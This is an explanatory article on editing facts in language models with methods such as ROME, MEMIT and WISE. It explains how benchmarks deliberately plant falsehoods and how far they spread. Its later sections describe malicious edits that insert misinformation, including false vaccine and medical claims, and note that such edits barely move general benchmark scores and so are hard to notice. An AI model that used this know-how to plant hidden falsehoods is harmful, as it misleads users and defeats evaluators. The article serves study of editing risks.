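# Misinformation and hallucination from editing language models with deliberately false facts

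## How a fact is edited, and why the test facts are false

Knowledge editing changes a trained language model's answers about particular facts without retraining the model from scratch. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text, and it learns facts as a by-product of training on very large amounts of writing. Some of those facts are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. Retraining takes a lot of computing power, so researchers look for ways to replace individual answers using less. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) formally defined the task and introduced an early set of measures for it. In one of its examples, a model that output "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia was edited to answer "Windhoek".

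In some of the best-known tests of model editing, researchers replace a true fact with a false one and count the edit as a success when the model gives the false answer. Such an edit can cause two harms. The model may repeat the inserted falsehood, and it may also make further errors that nobody intended. Telling the two apart is not easy, and it depends on how editing works.

### Facts as triples

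Editing research writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o). For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" becomes (Eiffel Tower, located in the city of, Paris). An edit changes only the object, producing a new triple (s, r, o*), such as (Eiffel Tower, located in the city of, Rome). This example comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who introduced the editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To see which object a model holds, they turn the subject and relation into an unfinished sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and look at the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.

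The notation is the same whether the new object is true or false. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) calls a correction "knowledge amendment" and a false edit "knowledge disruption", but writes both with the same formula. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still defines an edit as a change of object, and illustrates it with the false sentence "Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs".

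In *Event-level Knowledge Editing*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that single triples are an unnatural unit of editing, because facts change when events happen. If the footballer Lionel Messi moved to Inter Milan, his club would change, but so would his league, and his old club would need a new captain. A triple that only swaps the club doesn't specify those other changes. The objection is stronger for false edits than for the updates Peng and colleagues had in mind. No event moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, so nothing determines whether Gustave Eiffel worked in Italy or what now stands on the site in Paris.

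### The families of methods

The simplest way to edit a fact is fine-tuning, which is more training on the new sentence. It adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until "Rome" becomes the likely continuation. But fine-tuning can also change the model's answers about other subjects. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, every false edit succeeded, but the model then got nearly 90% of questions about related subjects wrong. Most other methods are designed to reduce this side effect.

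**Locate-and-edit methods** find the weights involved in recalling a fact and change them directly. To find them, Meng and colleagues used a procedure they call causal tracing. They ran the model GPT-2 XL on a true sentence and recorded its internal states. They then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal state at a time to its clean value, to see which states raised that probability again. Apart from the states just before the output, where an effect was expected, the strongest effect came at the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers. Restoring a single state there raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. Most of that effect ran through the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately,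 and little through attention, which moves information between tokens.

ROME rewrites one such layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presented its successor, MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can write thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit, a later method in the same line, first projects the change onto directions that the knowledge to be preserved does not use.

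**Trained editor networks** replace the hand-derived calculation with a second neural network, which takes the requested edit as input and outputs a change to the first model's weights. De Cao and colleagues trained theirs to make the model give the new answer while keeping its probabilities on other questions close to the original ones. MEND and MALMEN are later designs. MALMEN combines many edits by solving a least-squares problem, according to *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025). Training an editor network takes hours or days, but Meng and colleagues estimate that it then makes each edit in about a tenth of a second, compared with two seconds for ROME.

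**Added memory** leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the edits separately. In SERAC, a classifier checks whether a question is within the scope of a stored edit. If so, a separate, usually smaller model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. GRACE keeps a table of replacement values for internal states and substitutes one when a question is about an edited fact.

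**In-context editing** puts the new fact in the prompt, for instance after the words "Imagine that", without changing the model's weights or adding components to it. The edit lasts only as long as the fact stays in the prompt.

Papers from 2026 still group editing methods in much the same way. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) lists locate-and-edit methods, trained editors and external memories. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) adds that locate-and-edit methods are precise for small batches but work less well when repeated edits interfere with one another. Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on many machine-written documents that all treat a claim as true, and is closer to ordinary training than to any of these methods.

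### The ROME update

ROME is worth working through because its formula is short and shows where side effects come from. Meng and colleagues treat the second weight matrix of a feed-forward layer as a simple memory. A vector called a key goes in, the matrix multiplies it, and a vector called a value comes out. The key stands for a subject, and the value carries what the model has stored about it. Writing a new fact then means changing the matrix so that the Eiffel Tower's key returns a value that leads to "Rome":

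Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The symbols are as follows.

- W is the weight matrix before the edit, and Ŵ is the matrix after it.
- k* is the key for the subject. To get it, the method averages the layer's activity at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" over a small set of texts with different random openings.
- v* is the value the layer should return. An optimization searches for a vector that makes "Rome" the likely answer while leaving the model's account of what kind of thing the Eiffel Tower is roughly as it was.
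- C records how the layer's keys vary and overlap in ordinary text. In formal terms C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the existing keys. Nobody can list all of those, so Meng and colleagues estimate C, up to scale, from 100,000 samples of the layer's activity on Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- Λ (capital lambda) is a vector. Its numerator is the gap between the value wanted and the value the old matrix gives; its denominator is a single number that scales the correction.
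- ᵀ means transpose, which turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row makes a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name.

The formula solves a standard problem in linear algebra. Suppose training has made W the best least-squares fit between the old keys K and their values V. The edit should keep that fit as good as possible while satisfying Ŵk* = v* exactly. Adding this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ and subtracting the equation for the old matrix leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. The constraint Ŵk* = v* then determines Λ.

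A toy case with two dimensions makes the effect visible. Let C and W both be the identity matrix, which returns any vector unchanged. Let k* = (1, 0) be the Eiffel Tower's key and v* = (0, 1) the value that means "Rome". Before the edit, the key returns itself, (1, 0), so the gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). Multiplying Λ by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and adding that to the identity gives

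Ŵ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

where each inner bracket is a row. The edited key now returns (0, 1), as intended. An unrelated key, (0, 1), returned (0, 1) before the edit and still does. But take a key that resembles the Eiffel Tower's, say (0.8, 0.6), and imagine that it belongs to the Louvre. Before the edit it returned (0.8, 0.6). Now it returns (0, 1.4). Nobody asked for any change to the Louvre, and its value has moved a long way in the direction of "Rome".

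After the edit, any key k returns its old value plus Λ times (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, a number that measures how much k overlaps with k*. In the toy case the overlap is 0 for the unrelated key and 0.8 for the Louvre, so the Louvre gets 80% of the change meant for the Eiffel Tower. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room for keys with little overlap, and C⁻¹ reduces the disturbance to common keys, but neither guarantees that other keys are unaffected. In the ROME paper's own test on GPT-2 XL, a single edit did only modest damage on average. The model preferred the correct answer for similar subjects in 78.1% of cases before the edit and 75.4% after it.

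The derivation also assumes that C has an inverse. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Editing Large Language Models* that it has none for OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. ROME succeeded on only 37% of false edits to that model, compared with nearly 100% on the larger GPT-NeoX-20B.

### Three measures of an edit

Researchers mostly judge an edit by three measures: whether the model gives the new fact, whether its other answers reflect the consequences of that fact, and whether everything else stays the same. The names and details of these measures vary from paper to paper.

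*Edit success* is the share of cases in which the edited model gives the new answer to the edited question. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* includes rewordings of the question in this measure, so that a model cannot pass by memorizing one wording. Other papers score rewordings separately as "generalization".

*Portability* is the share of related questions to which the new fact carries over. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2023 because rewordings often differ by only a word or two. They tested other names for the same subject, the same relation asked in reverse, and questions that need one further step of reasoning. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example that editing who the US president is should also change the answer to a question about the president's party. ROME has a known weakness with reversed relations. According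 to the ROME paper, "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits.

*Locality*, which some papers call specificity, is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same.

| Measure | Example question after the edit | Answer that passes | True in the real world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | In which city is the Eiffel Tower? | Rome | No |
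| Portability | In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | Italy | No |
| Locality | In which city is the Louvre? | The model's answer before the edit, normally Paris | Normally yes |

This form of locality compares the edited model's answers with the original model's answers, not with the truth. If the original model placed the Louvre in Lyon, the edited model passes by placing it in Lyon again. Locality is also uninformative on its own, because a method that changes nothing scores perfectly. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) therefore treats locality as invalid when edit success is low. For example, when Meng and colleagues used MEND to write 10,000 false facts into GPT-J together, the edited model scored 83.0% on similar subjects, almost the same as the unedited model's 83.5%. Its edit success was 15.7%, compared with 15.2% for the unedited model.

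### What a CounterFact record contains

The false facts in these tests come largely from CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues released with ROME. It has 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects and 749 objects. Each record starts from a true triple in ParaRel, an earlier collection of facts and hand-written sentence templates. ParaRel's subjects and objects all have entries in the public database Wikidata. The false object comes from a weighted random draw among the objects that ParaRel pairs with the same relation. The false fact is therefore not absurd, since a city replaces another city and a sport replaces another sport.

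One published record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It contains:

- the edit itself, as the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" with the true and the false answer;
- two rewordings, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in";
- ten prompts about other institutions that really are in Ankara, among them the Turkish Red Crescent, whose answers should not change;
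- ten openings for longer text, with repeats, such as "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating".

Meng and colleagues chose neighbors that share the edited subject's true answer. For the Eiffel Tower, whose true answer is Paris, these would be places such as the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. The researchers expected the keys of such neighbors to lie close to the edited key, which makes these subjects the most likely to be affected by a leak like the one in the toy example. Careful and crude methods had performed almost equally on questions about random unrelated subjects. For the longer texts, each record also includes Wikipedia articles about things that truly have the new property, so that a program can compare their vocabulary with the model's output.

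CounterFact's own scoring is looser than the definition of edit success above. An edit passes when the model gives the false object a higher probability than the true one. A model that puts Rome at 2% and Paris at 1% would pass, even if its top answer were neither city. Yao and colleagues, and several later groups, require the new object to be the model's top answer.

### Why the targets are false

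An editing test has to separate the effect of the edit from what the model could already do. If the target is a true fact, many models will answer correctly without any editing, and the method gets credit for an answer it didn't produce. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested Llama2-7B on three widely used sets of true facts before any edit, and it scored 47.40%, 37.49% and 61.35%.

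Early tests had a related weakness even when the target was not the model's own answer. For question answering, De Cao and colleagues used the model's lower-ranked guesses as new answers, and these were already fairly probable. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), by Peter Hase and colleagues, argued for harder targets, and Meng and colleagues cite it as a reason for building CounterFact from statements that start with low scores. An unedited model is unlikely to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so if it does so after the edit, the edit is probably the cause.

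Results from unedited models support this reasoning, since editing has less room to show an effect on true facts, and more on false ones, as models improve. Across three sizes of GPT-2, from 345 million to 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on zsRE, which tests true facts, rises from 18.8% to 20.6% to 22.2%. On CounterFact, the same models give the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 25.0%, 23.9% and 22.2% of cases, and the larger GPT-J does so in about 16%.

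In those remaining cases, however, the model already preferred the false answer before the edit, so there was no firmly stored true fact to overwrite. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, checked two sets of 10,000 prompts that another group had derived from CounterFact and described as facts the models got right. Pythia 6.9B gave the true answer first for 9,137 of its prompts, but GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179. An unfiltered test therefore mixes two different tasks, replacing a fact and adding a missing one.

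Editing tests can also use true facts, as long as someone first confirms that the model gets them wrong, because the test only needs an answer that the model does not already give. Hase and colleagues proposed judging methods only by their ability to correct mistakes, while conceding that the same methods could still serve malicious ends. Huang and colleagues built a benchmark this way. They collected more than 12,000 wrong answers from each of three models and tested corrections on a sample of around 2,000 per model. Accuracy on those exact questions therefore started at zero, though the models already got some rewordings right. This approach takes more work than using false facts, because each new model makes different mistakes and needs its own list, whereas choosing a false object takes one random draw.

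The two designs can also give very different results for the same method. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* reports that FT-M, a form of fine-tuning confined to one layer, installed 100% of false facts about popular subjects in the chat version of Llama2-7B. In the base version, it corrected only around 60% of the real mistakes on Huang and colleagues' list. The gap may be partly due to the different model versions and questions, but it is still a reason not to treat success at installing false facts as evidence that a method is good at fixing errors.

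### The intended falsehood and hallucination

A high score on a test with false targets means the edited model reliably states or favors something untrue. In the MEMIT experiment with 10,000 CounterFact edits, GPT-J preferred the false answer 98.9% of the time, so a single model held nearly ten thousand planted falsehoods. Many other reported scores come from editing one fact, testing it and undoing the edit before the next, so no single model ever held them all. The researchers saw these results as a success in precise editing. The ROME paper presents its technique as a tool for studying how models store facts, but also warns that it could be used to plant misinformation.

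"The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is an intended falsehood. It is misinformation, since the model presents false content as true, but the model has not malfunctioned. Huang and colleagues use "hallucination" for any non-factual content that a model generates, which suits a study of how to correct errors from any source. For edited models, it is more useful to limit the word to false or unsupported content that the model produces without anyone having supplied it, which excludes the Eiffel Tower claim.

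A model edited to say "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" might also make other false statements. "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy" follows from the edit and ordinary geography, and portability tests count it as correct, so it belongs with the intended falsehood. "The Louvre is in Rome" is a leak, and it counts as a hallucination because no one supplied it and the edit does not imply it. A locality test would catch it if the test included a question about the Louvre.

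The fourth is an actual output from Meng and colleagues' experiments. After the ROME edit, a model placed the tower "right across from St. Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy". The edit supplied only the city, and a building in Rome need not be opposite St. Peter's. Meng and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that even after a successful edit, the model will guess plausible new facts "that have no basis in evidence". None of the three measures would count this sentence as an error. CounterFact's check on longer texts might even give it a higher score, because it looks for the vocabulary of Wikipedia articles about things that really are in Rome.

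## How far one false fact spreads through a model's answers

People who ask an edited model about the Eiffel Tower will rarely type the exact sentence used in the edit. They may word the question differently, ask about the country instead of the city, or ask something that depends on the location, such as which airport to fly to. How much misinformation one false edit causes depends on how many of these questions the model answers falsely. In tests so far, a falsehood written into the weights often appears in answers to reworded questions, less often in answers about related facts, and seldom in conclusions that draw on several facts. A falsehood supplied in the prompt usually affects more of these answers.

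### What would have to change if the tower were in Rome

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of "ripple effects", the other facts that a model has to change, add or drop to stay consistent with an edit. Some edits have far more ripple effects than others. Moving Rome to France, for example, would also move the Colosseum and might change the language spoken in Rome, while giving the musician Prince a new sibling would affect little beyond his family.

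Cohen and colleagues test six kinds of question, all within two steps of the edited subject or object. Five of the six kinds apply to the Eiffel Tower.

| Kind of question | Example | Answer if the tower were in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | In which city is the Tour Eiffel? | Rome |
| Logical generalization | In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | Italy |
| Compositionality I (continues from the new object) | Which river runs through the Eiffel Tower's city? | The Tiber |
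| Compositionality II (starts from another subject) | In which city is the tower named after Gustave Eiffel? | Rome |
| Relation specificity | How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | 330 meters, as before |

The sixth kind, preservation, covers relations with several right answers. Giving Prince a new sibling should not delete the ones he already has.

The list of questions about the tower could be much longer, covering its postcode, its nearest metro station and the view from the top. Some questions on it would have no right answer.

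To measure ripple effects, Cohen and colleagues built a test set called RippleEdits from Wikidata. It has 2,000 real facts that were new at the time and 2,000 false ones. Half of the false facts are about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average. A question counts only if the model answered it correctly before the edit and the edit worked, so the scores measure how far a successful edit spreads.

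### The edited question and its rewordings

Success rates on the edited question can be misleading because many tests use teacher forcing. The tester gives the model both the question and the target answer, and checks whether the model would have predicted each token of that answer. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that one mistake can't lead to another in such a test, because later predictions don't depend on what the model produced earlier. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead let edited models write until they stopped naturally, and had another model judge the answers. On CounterFact, this change lowered ROME's measured edit success on Llama-3-8B from 99.9% to 87.7%. Success on reworded questions was 49.1%.

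In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) also judged answers by their meaning. They planted false statements such as "Vaccines contain microchips" in five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After ROME edits, Llama-3-8B gave the planted answer to 90% of the edited questions, 70% of the rewordings and 72% of questions that used another name for the subject, such as "What do immunizations contain?" Before the edits, the figures were 1%, 10% and 2%.

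Results varied a lot between models. Fine-tuning scored only 35% on the edited questions for one version of Mistral-7B, while in-context editing reached 99% on another. The rewordings are also not always neutral. One asks what vaccines are "claimed" to contain, and a truthful model could answer "microchips".

An edited model can also give the planted answer where it contradicts the edit. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the example of an edit that changes the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", which is true in the real world but contradicts the edit. All nine methods they tested failed on negated questions in all four datasets. Editing with the negated sentence made little difference, and the models still answered "English" to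 the positive question.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits tie a name to a word without changing much else. Consistent with this, all the methods did considerably worse when the model had to judge whether the planted claim was true. Someone who doubts an edited model's answer and asks "Is that true?" may therefore get a reply that contradicts it.

### Facts next to the false one

Cohen and colleagues used ROME to plant false facts about popular subjects in LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on the RippleEdits benchmark. The edited model gave the new answer for every alias tested, but it got only 22.0% of the logical consequences right, 37.4% of the questions that continue from the new object, and 16.2% of those that start from another subject. With in-context editing instead of ROME, those last three scores were 57.2%, 85.1% and 67.6%.

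GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8% on logical consequences when the subjects were chosen at random, but 5.5% when they were popular. Cohen and colleagues think this may be because a popular subject has many more facts that depend on the edited one. The Eiffel Tower is a popular subject, so it would probably be a hard case.

An edited model that fails a test has not necessarily returned to the truth. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA by hand. The model gave its original answer in 20.5% of them, declined to answer or called the matter unknown in 45%, and produced a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. So a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still place it in France, answer that its country is unknown, or name a third country, which is an error that the editor did not introduce on purpose.

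### Conclusions that combine several facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of reasoning. Each item links two to four facts from Wikidata, so that the object of one fact is the subject of the next, and up to four of the facts are changed.

The question in one chain is where the employer of the creator of the film character WALL-E has its headquarters. The true answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and worked for Pixar. One edit changes the creator to the engineer James Watt, whose employer in the chain is the University of Glasgow. Another moves the university to Beijing, so the expected answer becomes Beijing.

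The MQuAKE paper formally defines the correct answer as the true one for the original model and the one implied by the false facts for the edited model. A high score after editing therefore means the model reasons well from falsehoods. The scoring is lenient because each question comes in three wordings and the model needs to answer only one of them correctly.

The edited models did badly on multi-step questions. GPT-J answered 40.5% of them correctly before editing. After ROME edits, it gave the newly implied answer to only 7.4%, although it could recall every fact in the chain in 84.6% of cases. Prompting it to reason step by step raised the score to 19.9% overall, with 37.3% on two-step questions and 7.7% on four-step ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the methods hard-code a fact into the model, which then does not use it as knowledge.

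Unlike MQuAKE's questions, which name each step, the 5,010 questions in ReCoE leave the model to work out the steps itself. *Propagation and Pitfalls* (Hua, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the set. In one question, the model must say whether the Chicago Blackhawks or the Pittsburgh Penguins have won more Stanley Cups, after edits that swap their totals of six and five. Others involve superlatives, sorting, counting, adding and subtracting. The score is the share of answers that change from the original to the false one.

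For a 13-billion-parameter model reasoning step by step, that share was 44.7% with the false facts in the prompt, 11.5% after fine-tuning and 5.5% after MEMIT. A 33-billion-parameter model gained about ten points when the facts were in the prompt but only one from fine-tuning. The edited models mostly gave the new facts when asked directly but often failed to recall them while reasoning. MEMIT also made their reasoning incoherent.

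### The same tests on newer models

A broader comparison came out in May 2026. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, combined several earlier test sets into one of 6,863 items:

- 968 everyday false facts and 100 specialist ones, tested with single-step questions;
- 3,000 MQuAKE chains with false facts;
- 1,868 MQuAKE chains with real updates;
- 127 biased statements and 800 items on harmful behavior.

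They used a corrected version of the 3,000 false chains. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that when all the edits in the original version were available together, the expected answers to 998 questions were wrong because of edits meant for other questions.

The main open models tested are Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B as older comparisons. Mao and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 using prompts alone. The newest of these, DeepSeek-R1, was released in January 2025, so the results are not direct evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

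The methods include Knowledge Neurons, ROME and MEMIT (all locate-and-edit), IKE (in-context), WISE (added memory) and, in some comparisons, fine-tuning. MeLLo, DeepEdit and PokeMQA are prompt-based methods designed for multi-hop questions.

For single-step questions, Mao and colleagues measure edit success (including rewordings), portability and locality. They define portability more narrowly than many other papers do, and their example is other names for the same subject. For chains, they measure how often the model recalls each edited fact, gets the individual steps right, and reaches the right final answer. The results for Llama-3-8B follow. Where there are two scores, the first is from before editing.

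| Method | Edit success | Portability | Locality | Multi-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Neurons | 22.0% → 21.1% | 22.1% → 21.4% | 95.8% | 15.9% → 16.8% |
| ROME | 22.0% → 99.1% | 22.1% → 58.4% | 41.7% | 15.6% → 21.0% |
| MEMIT | 22.0% → 72.1% | 22.1% → 38.7% | 36.8% | 15.0% → 16.1% |
| IKE | 22.0% → 60.3% | 22.1% → 51.5% | 64.1% | 13.8% → 30.1% |
| WISE | 22.0% → 100% | 22.1% → 98.6% | 100% | 13.3% → 47.9% |

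Mao and colleagues do not state which final answer they count as correct in the multi-hop test. Their metrics and the rule about three wordings come from MQuAKE, which counts the answer implied by the false facts. The results fit that reading, since planting falsehoods raised the scores, which would be strange if only true answers counted. If that reading is right, ROME's 21.0% is the share of chains in which Llama-3-8B carried the falsehood through to the final answer, and editing raised that share by only about five points.

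Some of that weakness may come from errors on the individual steps. After ROME edits, the model got 59.4% of them right. If each step succeeded or failed independently at that rate, the mix of two-, three- and four-step chains would give a final score of about 24%, close to the actual 21%. Errors on individual steps cannot explain the older GPT-J result, where the model usually knew every step and still got the conclusion wrong.

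The unedited Llama-3-8B also gave the planted answer 22% of the time, which is odd. Chen and colleagues, who used a different mix of questions, found 1%. Mao and colleagues do not describe their scoring in detail, but they used EasyEdit, a toolkit that Yang and colleagues also used. Earlier editing studies often gave credit for each matching token, so an answer that merely shared a token with the planted one could earn partial credit. If Mao and colleagues did the same, their scores before and after editing are probably somewhat too high.

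### Falsehoods kept outside the weights

The same doubt applies more strongly to WISE, which has by far the best results in the table. When Yang and colleagues let the models write freely, WISE's edit success on Llama-3-8B and CounterFact fell from 80.7% to 21.2%, mainly because the models gave the intended answer and then added wrong information. A WISE-edited model may therefore state the planted falsehood quite reliably, but in a less convincing text than its score suggests. WISE's multi-hop advantage also depends on the model. For Mistral-7B, multi-hop accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 25.7%.

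Mao and colleagues classify WISE as in-context editing and conclude that in-context methods consistently beat methods that change the weights on edit success. IKE, which unlike WISE works through the prompt, did not beat ROME on edit success for any of the three main open models, but it did on multi-hop accuracy for all three.

Methods designed for multi-hop questions spread a false fact to more answers because they bring it in at the step that depends on it. MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues introduced with MQuAKE, keeps the edits in a list and has the model split a question into smaller ones. For each smaller question, the model drafts an answer, retrieves the most similar edit from the list, checks whether the two conflict, and uses the edit if they do.

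In one example, a model must name the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen. It first answers "Jared Kushner", then "United States". It then finds a stored edit that makes Kushner a Canadian citizen, and its final answer is "Ottawa".

With PokeMQA, which also splits questions into steps, DeepSeek-R1 gave the answer implied by the false facts in 70.1% of cases, compared with 69.5% for GPT-4 and 63.2% for GPT-3.5. On a stricter measure from *PokeMQA* (2023), which also requires every intermediate answer to be right, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.6%. It therefore reached some of the implied answers through intermediate answers that did not follow from the edits.

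These figures are for one edited question at a time, which can involve up to four false facts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.9% with the edits for 100 questions in place, 55.2% with 1,000, and 46.0% with all 3,000. Plain IKE fell from 28.9% to 12.5%.

Retrieval is one likely cause of the decline. In Zhong and colleagues' tests of MeLLo on GPT-3.5, the system found all the edits it needed for 88.1% of questions when only one question's edits were stored, but for 59.7% when the edits for 3,000 questions were stored.

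Mao and colleagues take the high scores of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that stronger models are vulnerable. They are right in that a model that reasons better can draw more conclusions from a false premise. But the prompts tell the models to accept the stored facts, and a model that could not do this would be equally bad at using genuine updates. The false fact also affects the model's answers only while someone controls what goes into the prompt.

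### Which falsehoods spread most easily

Both Mao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues report that everyday falsehoods are easier to plant than specialist ones such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination". Chen and colleagues' detailed figures support a more limited conclusion. Across fifteen combinations of three methods and five models, the everyday falsehoods did better on the edited question itself in nine and worse in six. When the question used another name for the subject, they did better in all fifteen, often by a wide margin. With ROME on Llama-3-8B, for example, the model gave the planted answer to 72% of such questions for everyday falsehoods and 29% for specialist ones. This may be because the models do not always treat technical terms with the same meaning as equivalent.

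Mao and colleagues also compared false facts with real changes over time, such as a new head of government. Llama-3-8B edited with ROME reached 45.6% multi-hop accuracy on the real changes and 21.0% on the false facts. All five open models scored higher on the real changes, with both ROME and IKE. Mao and colleagues conclude that models accept an edit more readily when it is plausible.

The two sets of questions differ in other ways, though. About 76% of the update questions need only two steps, compared with 38% of the questions about false facts. Each update question involves a single edit, while a question about false facts can involve up to four. The updates date from 2021 to 2023, so a newer model's training data may already include some of them. Zhong and colleagues left the model Vicuna-7B out of this test for that reason.

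Their own results for GPT-J, an older model, showed the opposite pattern. After ROME edits, it answered 0.3% of the multi-hop questions about updates and 7.4% of those about false facts. It is still uncertain whether plausibility itself helps an edit spread.

### False medical facts

The largest test of false medical edits is *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024), published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They used the ROME formula on a single layer, about 1% of the weights, to plant 1,025 false biomedical statements in four models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. One, Meditron-7B, was trained specifically for medicine. They wrote the statements and 5,125 test prompts with help from GPT-4o. A doctor checked 50 entries and found 47 consistent with the intended falsehood.

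The edits made the false completion much more probable and the true one less probable, both for the original prompts and for rewordings. The falsehoods also appeared in longer answers. GPT-J, edited to describe the blood-pressure drug nitroprusside as a treatment for high blood sugar, repeated the claim in several contexts. Across the test set, the models' free-form text became significantly more similar in meaning to the false statements introduced by the edits.

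Han and colleagues infer that the models had fully incorporated the false facts and could reason with them. Their evidence is weak, because text can become more similar to a false statement just by repeating it. The multi-hop results also suggest that models edited this way often fail to reason from a planted fact.

They also tested Llama-3-8B on questions from the US medical licensing exam, after planting false statements related to each question. The model's answer changed in 36.0% of cases. This suggests that planted facts can affect more realistic questions, but a changed answer is not necessarily wrong, since the unedited model makes mistakes too.

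Later medical research has paid more attention to data poisoning than to model editing. In data poisoning, someone puts false material into the data used to train or fine-tune a medical model. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes work on this by Alber and colleagues. Chen and colleagues include medicine among the five specialist fields they test, but they give only a combined score for all five.

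### Whether anyone would notice

Han and colleagues found that their edits left the models' ability to predict ordinary text unchanged. Mao and colleagues describe malicious edits as hard to notice because they barely change scores on general benchmarks. After ROME planted misinformation in Llama-3-8B, the model's score went from 62.2% to 61.1% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, and from 33.0% to 31.9% on the trivia questions of NaturalQuestions. Its mathematics score stayed at 99.6%, and its score on a test of logical inference fell from 85.2% to 83.9%.

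Those averages come from only five edits per dataset. They are also not fully independent of earlier work, since the rows for biased edits match those from Chen and colleagues to the last digit. But Chen and colleagues had found much the same for misinformation. They also found that using ROME to correct a model's real mistakes moved its benchmark scores about as much as planting falsehoods did, so the scores could not be used to distinguish harmful edits from helpful ones.

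ROME's locality score is evidence against the claim. In the same study, Llama-3-8B kept only 41.7% of its answers to questions that the edit should not have affected. The two findings are compatible because general benchmarks cover a huge range of subjects, and a handful of edits will touch very few of them. Locality questions are tied to a particular edit, and in RippleEdits they cover other facts about the same subject. A false ROME edit would therefore be easy to miss on general benchmarks, but not when someone who already knows the subject asks several questions about it. After WISE edits, the three main open models kept all of their locality answers, so those questions would not have revealed the edits.

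## Errors that nobody put into the model

When an edit changes answers it should not affect, some of the new answers will be falsehoods that nobody supplied. An edit can alter answers about similar subjects, the new fact can conflict with related facts the model still contains, and editing can damage the model as a whole. Most of the evidence comes from false edits, so it is unclear how much of the harm arises because the new fact is false and how much any edit would have caused.

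### Leakage to similar subjects

CounterFact's questions about similar subjects are meant to detect when an edit changes other facts, such as when an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location also changes the model's answer about the Louvre's. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) makes this test harder by putting the false statement in front of the question. After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the prompt repeats that claim, followed by a question about the native language of the philosopher Montesquieu. The answer should still be French. This is closer to real use, because someone who has just read an edited answer may well ask about something similar next.

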